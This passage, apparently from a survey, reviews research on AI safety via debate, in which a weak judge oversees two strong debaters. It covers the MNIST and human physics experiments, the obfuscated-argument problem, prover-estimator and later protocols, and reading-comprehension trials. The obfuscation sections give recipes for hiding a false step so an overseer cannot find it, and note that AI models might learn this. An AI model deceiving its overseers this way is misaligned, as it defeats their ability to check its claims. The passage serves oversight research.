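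In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named a digit at the start, and then they took turns revealing pixels, up to six in total. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. If the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6, the liar would reveal pixels along the bottom curve, and the honest player would answer with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. The judge then rated which of the two digits was more likely, and the player who had named it won.

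The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar's most successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a 4 passed easily for a 9. This was probably because the rules let players reveal only inked pixels, and the best way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, whereas in the debate it compared only two. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge chose among all ten and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate therefore beat random pixels by about 15 and 12 percentage points, instead of 30 and 37. They did not test the judge with a single adviser choosing the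 pixels, so the results don't show how much the opponent added.

The players chose each move with a tree search that tried 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge's own network to evaluate each one. This is a reasonable way to approximate perfect play against a fixed judge, which was its purpose. But the experiment involved no language, no human judge and no trained debaters.

The MNIST experiment also left out the mechanism behind the theorem. In the prime example, Alice makes a claim about a large range and Bob forces her to break it down, but the MNIST players made no claims about parts of the image that the judge couldn't see. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Kovařík and Carey (2019), analyses games like the MNIST one, where players can only reveal facts. Such a debate is sure to reach the truth if each player can reveal every relevant fact, but with fewer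 moves the error can be very large. For example, a judge who had seen all but one of an image's pixels could still only guess whether the number of black pixels was odd or even.

A second game came closer to the theory. Two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued in ordinary language about which it was, before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal one pixel. If one player said a spot was green and the other knew it wasn't, the other could reveal it and win, so staying silent conceded the point. Irving and colleagues played this game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because making up a detailed lie takes time.

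The game also shows the limits of pixels as evidence. An early player found it practically impossible to prove with one pixel that an animal had whiskers. Debaters can also agree about every pixel but disagree about what the pixels mean. In another round, the player pointed out that the animal had a tortoiseshell coat, which dogs can't have. That was true, but a judge who knew little about animals would have had to take it on trust, and a liar could have invented a similar fact.

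### Why amplification has the same reach

PSPACE has two standard descriptions. One, which corresponds to debate, is the set of problems that a game with polynomially many moves can settle. The other, which corresponds to amplification, is the set of problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly splitting questions into smaller ones, to a polynomial depth.

The primes example shows why these are equivalent. Under amplification, a person asks one copy of the model how many primes there are up to 50, asks another how many there are from 51 to 100, and adds the answers. Each copy splits its own range the same way until only single numbers are left. The resulting tree has a hundred numbers at the bottom but is only seven levels deep, so a computer can work through it one branch at a time with little memory. In a debate, Alice states the totals and Bob chooses one branch to inspect. Amplification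 builds an answer from the whole tree, but a debate follows only one path, which is enough to test an answer if Bob can find the path with the error.

Debate and amplification still differ in what people must do. If a judge can compare any two vacation destinations, a debate over a thousand of them needs only two moves: Alice names the one she claims is best, and Bob names a better one if he can. An amplification tree that compares destinations in pairs needs about ten levels. Debate can also work when no person could think of subquestions good enough to expose a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues note that amplification would gain the same advantage if developers trained the question-asking model to act as an opponent.

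The two methods also learn differently. In its simplest form, amplification learns by imitating each combined answer, while debate learns from one verdict on a whole exchange. The equivalence therefore concerns what perfect versions of the two methods could do, and is no reason to expect success or failure in training one to carry over to the other.

### What experiments can test

The claim about lying is empirical, unlike the mathematical results about the size of PSPACE, its two descriptions and the number of bits a perfect judge must read. It may hold for some kinds of question, or some groups of judges, and fail for others.

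Irving and colleagues proposed making one debater honest and the other a liar. If the honest debater can beat every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play perfectly would become honest. But an experiment can only test the liars it includes. Although the tree search came close to covering every lie about a digit, nobody can search every misleading claim about an economic policy. A long run of honest wins is encouraging, but a more skilful liar might still succeed.

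Experiments can also measure whether training leads to honest play or rewards persuasion at the expense of truth, and whether the debaters end up weaker than ordinary models. It is harder to measure whether debaters admit ignorance at the right times. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often to be useful, but they might not notice a debater falsely claiming that a question is unanswerable if its opponent couldn't disprove the claim.

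The most important unknown is whether people can judge debates well enough. Irving and colleagues read the theorem as suggesting that above some level of judging ability, the debaters' abilities become the main limit on what debate can achieve. The mathematics gives no way to calculate that level for people, so only experiments with human judges can show whether they reach it.

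## Obfuscated arguments: how debates between people failed

A team at OpenAI, including Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, held debates in 2019 and 2020 with people as both debaters and judges, to find out whether people can judge debates well enough. The team blocked most of the ways a dishonest debater could win, but found one that it couldn't block.

### Physics puzzles

*Writeup* (2020) describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. Debaters who knew physics stood in for a capable AI system, and judges without that knowledge stood in for its supervisors. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. Everyone saw the same question, so the gap between debaters and judges was in capability.

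The team wanted questions that debaters understood well and judges found confusing. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what slinkies do but nobody could explain why.

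The team first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with those of judges who had read nothing and judges who had read one explanation. The workers rushed, but debates still didn't work reliably when the team used smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters. The team then stopped trying to measure small differences and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win.

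This was a quick way to find faults, but it produced little evidence that anyone else could check. The team mostly debated among themselves, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders who were good at deception to try to beat trained honest debaters, starting with a small pilot. Judges qualified by answering five critical-reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one easy physics question wrong. The team's reports describe what went wrong in debates but give no win rates. Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, in an April 2021 interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

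### Closing the loopholes

In the early debates, people exchanged short messages, and the dishonest debater could dodge questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater understood the question but pretended not to, and asked a different one. Judges lost track of which points the debaters had answered.

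The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, and then both object to each other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection. The rounds continue until the disagreement is very narrow, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Under this structure, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and an honest opponent who had to attack one of them would find nothing false. The team therefore also let debaters argue about which answer was better, given everything in that round.

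Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step was attacked by choosing the meaning that made it true.

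The remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is now under attack, so it can't tailor the meaning to that attack. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning, and if they vary, it shows the judge the contradiction.

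Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team had to approximate this. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters could replay the debate from the original statement. This depended on some good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially longer than the question. The judge could not read a proof that long, but the debaters can question each other about any part of it and show the judge only the part in dispute.

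The team also had to decide who chooses the next point to argue about. The judge can't, because a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. If debaters are picked at random to choose, a dishonest one can return to the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate never ends. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can choose several times and regain all the lost points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to expose.

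For uncertain claims, the team used a scoring rule that heavily penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 98%, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the prize goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. If each debater's score is instead the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points on the honest one 98% of the time but loses 5.3 points the other 2%, and so comes out behind on average.

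### A flaw that neither debater can find

These rules all assume that the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's extra prime. Suppose instead that both can count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate the rest. Alice adds eight to the true total and splits the excess between the halves at each stage, so her numbers always look plausible. After 20 halvings there are about a million small ranges, and perhaps eight contain an error. If Bob has to guess at each stage, his chance of reaching a range with an error is about 1 in 131,000.

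Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the team's rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

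Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the few steps that make the argument fail.

A small example from logic shows how to build an obfuscated argument. A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. A dishonest debater wants to prove a false claim, F. The debater picks a claim A that, as far as anyone knows, has a 50% probability of being true, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false; otherwise, A is false.

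The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. To support A, the debater picks another uncertain claim, B, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, the debater does the same with a claim C. There are now four steps, and exactly one is false:

| A | The other claim | The false step |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
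| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Nobody knows whether A, B and C are true, so each step has a 25% chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 steps, only one of which is false, and even the dishonest debater doesn't know which.

The recipe for ordinary language is looser. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must help the argument even if it is false. If the debater does this many times, some of the claims will probably be false, but if the opponent can't say which, the debater can use them all to support a false conclusion.

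Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, the 617-digit number RSA-2048. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which side of X the smaller factor was on could find it by repeating this for about 1,000 values of X.

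The honest debater can present a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, and a proof that the test works. But the dishonest debater can give the same reply, that the proof contains a mistake somewhere and finding it is too hard.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work. The proof is short, so the honest debater could argue that any mistake in it would be easy to find, whereas everyone knows factoring is hard. They worried more about arguments in which the two sides look alike. They wrote that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including the iceberg and puzzles about a circular train track and a ball on a string.

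### What the judge sees

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the flaw 2% of the time. Otherwise, every step the judge checks will be sound, just as in an honest argument. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, checking 20 sound steps should raise the probability that it is honest only from 50% to 50.5%. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

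If the judge instead distrusted all long arguments, they would also reject honest ones. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and the judge gives each step an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. The judge should then give the whole argument a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of each step.

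The honest arguments in the physics debates had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each already had 20 to 30 steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If an argument needs all 30 steps, 99% confidence in each gives only 74% confidence in the conclusion.

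In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says it probably has no flaw, and the other says it probably has one but admits being unable to find it. The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that a flaw in an honest argument would be easy to find, as with the proof about RSA-2048. This fails if the claim is false, if the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or if the only reason to believe it is an intuition built up from many examples.

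Honest debaters often can't present their real reasoning, so it also isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty when an argument doesn't reflect how anyone would come to believe its conclusion. For example, a physicist may see that an approach based on energy will be simpler than one based on forces, because it has been simpler on many past problems. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to leave out this shortcut and spell out a much longer argument.

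### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano now called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They had hoped that clever models could find their way through enormous arguments and show the judge only the parts that mattered, even without the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes. They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources.

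In complexity theory, this means that debate can solve only problems in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur), rather than all of PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. MA is like NP, except that the checker may use randomness. Merlin, whom Arthur doesn't trust, gives him one proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, and his chance of a wrong verdict must be small. He can't settle a question whose only proofs are exponentially long.

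A reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that the honest one could quote any contradiction or unsupported statement. The reply was that this is close to how the researchers imagined running debate in practice, but that it works only if the argument is short enough to write down, which is the restriction to MA. Debate is also less necessary in that case. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if developers have the resources to check every step, they can train a model to imitate a human checker and run it over the whole proof.

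Debate could still help people verify arguments too long to follow unaided. It could also handle robust arguments, which fail only if they contain many flaws, because a random check would probably find one. But Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough.

The loss matters most for knowledge a model has learned from data. If a model trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, a debater could in theory claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data and let the opponent challenge either half. In practice, neither debater would remember how well the rule did on each example. Barnes, who had stopped working on debate by the time of the interview, described a possible complement called "imitative generalization", in which people judge whether the rules a model has learned are plausible.

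The problem also affects amplification, where someone might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. Nobody could tell this from a good split without inspecting the whole tree of subquestions.

The retreat to MA applies to the debate rules of 2020 and doesn't rule out better ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that mitigates the problem of obfuscated arguments under certain assumptions.

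### How strong is the evidence?

Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the theoretical problem years earlier. Their own contribution was to observe that a dishonest debater can often create this situation in ordinary language, and that it is hard to tell apart from honest debate.

The evidence for that observation is thin. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this. The team had made up several such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. This made Barnes pessimistic about debate, but Barnes didn't think other people necessarily should be. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. A physicist new to the arguments might have spotted the flaws quickly.

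The same reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might have only a feeling that the argument takes a messy route, which is hard to justify to someone who has never solved a physics problem. The difficulty may depend on the subject. Barnes thought a suspicious argument about mechanics might be recognisable, but had no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like.

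Another reader objected that most real disagreements come from clashing worldviews, in which each false belief makes the others harder to refute, so people would never agree about individual steps. This objection is less relevant here because the two debaters are copies of one model and share its knowledge, though it may be a serious problem for human debates about religion or politics.

No later experiment appears to have built obfuscated arguments on purpose and tested whether judges accept them. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still traced the problem to Barnes's 2020 work. The language-model experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, measured how well debate performed and didn't try to produce this failure. A good test would need debaters skilled at obfuscation. The discussion under the 2020 post raised the possibility that AI models could learn this strategy even if people aren't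 naturally good at it.

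## New debate protocols designed to prevent obfuscation

After 2020, researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, tried both limiting debate to arguments short enough to write out in full and changing the rules so that an honest debater no longer had to find a hidden flaw.

### Writing out the whole argument

Suppose a model drafts a long contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but nobody can afford to have lawyers check every draft the model produces in training. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed "doubly-efficient debate" for cases like this. One debater writes out a whole argument, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

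Doubly-efficient debate is named for its limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. This improves on the 2018 theorem, in which the honest debater needed unlimited power too.

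The paper also covers human judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the literature. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The final answer must not be too sensitive to small errors in these predictions. In a review with 1,000 such judgements, an error of 0.1 percentage points in each could add up to a different conclusion.

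The number of judgements is fixed but can still be large. With the published protocol's constants, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million ratings for an answer that is only mildly sensitive to errors. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. For a large computer program, she would have to document how and why every piece works. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate the debaters' abilities. In effect, the theorem establishes the weaker claim that Barnes and Christiano had fallen back on.

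The main theorem has a computer-checked proof in Lean, but the paper reports no experiments. Nobody appears to have trained models under these rules or tested them with people. The most similar work may be a method for training models to write mathematical proofs, which Li and colleagues describe as debate-like. One model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### How little the judge has to read

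In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their result about checking one step of a calculation to every problem that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle for a judge with limited time. The number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

Alice writes out her own reasoning and, after the debate, every step that a careful judge would take to reach a verdict. Bob can dispute one of those steps.

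When the answer may depend on any of a million bits, the judge must read at least roughly 20 of them. A judge who reads 20 bits, using each one to decide where to look next, could only ever look in about a million places. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

This result removes the worry that the judge in a debate would have too much to read, but it doesn't help with obfuscation because it still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open what happens when that power is limited, and whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

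### Why shorter arguments bring the problem back

These protocols require little reading but a lot of writing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by the team behind the 2023 doubly-efficient debate paper, explains what goes wrong when Alice tries to write less.

In complexity theory, an oracle is a source that answers a question in one step. The 2023 paper has one oracle, which represents human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds a second, which represents the rules of thumb the debaters learned in training. This oracle can answer some questions that people can't, and it returns "I don't know" for others.

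Suppose a model can settle a question in 1,000 steps using its rules of thumb, but explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation would have a million steps. If Alice instead writes her own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000.

But Alice can choose steps whose answers neither debater knows, claim to know them all, and get one wrong. Bob can't tell which step to dispute, so he would have to expand all 1,000, which brings the debate back to a million steps.

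The post suggests that Bob could expose Alice's false claim to knowledge by giving her a similar problem whose answer he knows. If Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factors in various ranges, Bob can multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy can't find the factors, Alice probably couldn't have known the answers in her original argument.

This only works if Bob can make problems that look like the real ones. He can do this when the task is to find an input that gives a particular scrambled output, because he can choose an input and scramble it himself. Proof-of-work puzzles don't allow this, because the output is fixed in advance and even one solved example is hard to find. A reader also asked why the fresh copy of Alice wouldn't just answer "I don't know". The team replied that this would count against her only if the two problems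 were known to be equally hard, and that they didn't know how to state such a condition usefully. They promised a different protocol with better properties.

### Prover-estimator debate

 

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, whereas the old rules required him to find the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the protocol in plain language, and the full paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues sets out the rules.

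1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would then be true. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
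5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

Suppose Alice claims that a program has no bugs because none of its three parts has any. She and her opponent, Bob, are both sure that there is exactly one bug, but neither knows where it is, and the judge has time to inspect only one part. Under the old rules, Bob has to choose a part, so he finds the bug only a third of the time.

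Under the new rules, Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the three parts has a bug and that each is equally likely to have it, which gives each part a 2/3 chance of being sound. These answers are consistent because every combination he allows contains a bug, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then picks a part and says whether 2/3 is too high or too low.

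| Alice says 2/3 is | If the part is sound (2 in 3) | If it has the bug (1 in 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Gains 1/3 | Loses 2/3 | 0 |
| Too high | Loses 1/3 | Gains 2/3 | 0 |

Alice can't gain unless she knows where the bug is. If she knew, she could pick the part with the bug, say "too high" and gain 2/3. But the debaters are meant to be copies of one model, so Bob should know as well and give that part a probability near 0.

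Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob's first probability favours her answer. She can therefore expect a net gain if she is honest, but almost nothing if she lies.

The paper proves a version of each half of this. Completeness means that if Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims, and makes a stable argument (explained below), she can guarantee herself a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Soundness means that whatever strategy Alice uses, including obfuscation, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can keep her from gaining from wrong answers.

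Soundness applies on average over many questions, so Alice may still do well with a particular lie. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could do this in practice without already knowing the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. Bob's work grows quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound on his work includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

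### The honest arguments it excludes

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can't add up to a large error about its conclusion. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose Alice has three true subclaims and her conclusion needs all of them. A dishonest Bob can deny the conclusion completely by saying that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. He is wrong by only 1/3 about each subclaim, so ρ is 3. If any two subclaims are enough for the conclusion, Bob has to say that two are false. He is then wrong by 2/3 about each, so ρ is 1.5 and Alice has twice as large an error to expose.

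The protocol makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, so that exposing Bob late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. A high ρ leaves little reward for honesty and makes training slow. With three rounds and ten subclaims in each, all of them necessary, training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. That is as many debates as there are subclaims at the bottom of the tree, so debate would save no work. With a ρ of 2, training would need about eight debates.

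The condition therefore excludes close votes and long proofs, since every step of a proof must hold. It allows conclusions that rest on plenty of evidence. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, for example, a few bad studies can't change the majority finding. In this example, ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

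The paper also shows how to make an unstable argument stable by taking a vote among many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten news reports that rely on one source may all be wrong together, and then the guarantee against lies fails too. Without voting, an unstable argument only makes the protocol less useful, because an honest Alice may lose but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain by lying.

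### Doubts about the new rules

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty in 2020 was distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can always stay safe by rejecting both. Barnes also said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. Irving agreed with the general assessment. Jacob Pfau, who has co-written related work with Irving, thought the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because they may not have realised that the problem threatens only completeness.

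Barnes seems to be right about the examples. A long physics argument whose conclusion depends on every step is about as unstable as an argument can be. Barnes acknowledged that the debaters in 2020 might have found more stable arguments if they had looked for independent lines of evidence.

Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, and that Bob would have no defence against a much stronger Alice. This assumption could fail in training if the two models develop different skills.

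Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges. If people tend to believe claims that sound positive, Alice can word her subclaims so that the judge's answers contradict each other. Bob then loses whether he predicts the judge's answers or stays consistent. Irving called this a big issue. If people make systematic errors, even checking the whole argument could give the wrong result, though some protocols may resist some kinds of error. He particularly worried about using these methods to supervise automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

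### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained models. They used small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters, to debate multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, because the theory requires an estimator that has adapted to the prover's current strategy.

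Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

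Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behaviour, and that the failure was not just due to scale. The first conclusion is sound, but the second goes beyond the evidence. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what successful training would produce. The estimator also learned from correct labels for individual subclaims, whereas the protocol is meant to work without them. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small and their debates shallow, and that they never tested obfuscated arguments.

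The experiment supports the criticism in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists have concentrated on which problems a judge can settle when they should concentrate on learning. No published study appears to have tried prover-estimator debate with people. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments had been too small to detect obfuscation, so the UK AI Security Institute hoped to see more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that probe for it.

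### A simpler protocol and a limit

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and he wins if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one, and the debate continues from there.

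Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact fewer than half do. She must have described at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting papers wrongly, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would change the result, and Bob can object on those grounds.

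The theorem is that an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and a lying Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 150 debates would give a 90% chance of catching her. Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

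However, repeating the debate makes the judge's reliability more important. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim in each debate, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 150 debates about 78% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some losses, so it would need more debates to tell honest players from dishonest ones.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If Bob and the judge can learn about the subclaims only by asking for human judgements, they need on the order of ρᵈ judgements to have a good chance of finding a flaw. This bound holds for each individual question, so they call their protocol instance-optimal. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody appears to have trained models with the protocol or run it with people.

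The limit might not apply if Bob could use his own knowledge of the subject, since he can solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had hoped for a similar protocol, one that could recognise when the debaters would know where any flaw was. In a short proof about prime numbers, for example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. Li and colleagues leave open whether any protocol can use such knowledge.

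Stable arguments may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single untrusted prover convinces the judge, even when the calculation depends on human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong, which is a special case of their own stability condition.

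## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

While theorists were changing the rules of debate, researchers at New York University began testing whether ordinary debate helps a judge at all. They gave the debaters a story and hid most or all of it from the judge, much as Irving and colleagues had hidden a photograph in 2018.

### Stories as a test of debate

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters choose questions that people answered correctly when they had unlimited time but often got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story. These questions have known answers that take careful reading to find. For each question, experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

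In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the question is what the ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer replaces the master with bounty hunters. The honest side quotes the ship telling a passenger that its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. The dishonest side uses the same line to argue that masters who want captives in good condition are probably bounty hunters. The honest side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story can't confirm this, but if it were false, the dishonest side could quote the passage that mentions them.

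This design creates an information gap, and because the stories are fiction, the judge can't fill it with general knowledge.

### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges open the story for only 90 seconds. They hired 14 freelance writers, who each wrote a short argument for an assigned answer and picked one to three passages to support it. The two writers on a question worked independently, so neither replied to the other. The judges were 194 online workers. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' passages, and some saw the story, passages and arguments.

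Judges did best with the quotations and no arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Of 91 judges surveyed afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

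Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals. In a second experiment that year, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also picked the best 16 of the 32 judges they tried out and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payments encouraged them to do so unless they were at least 60% sure.

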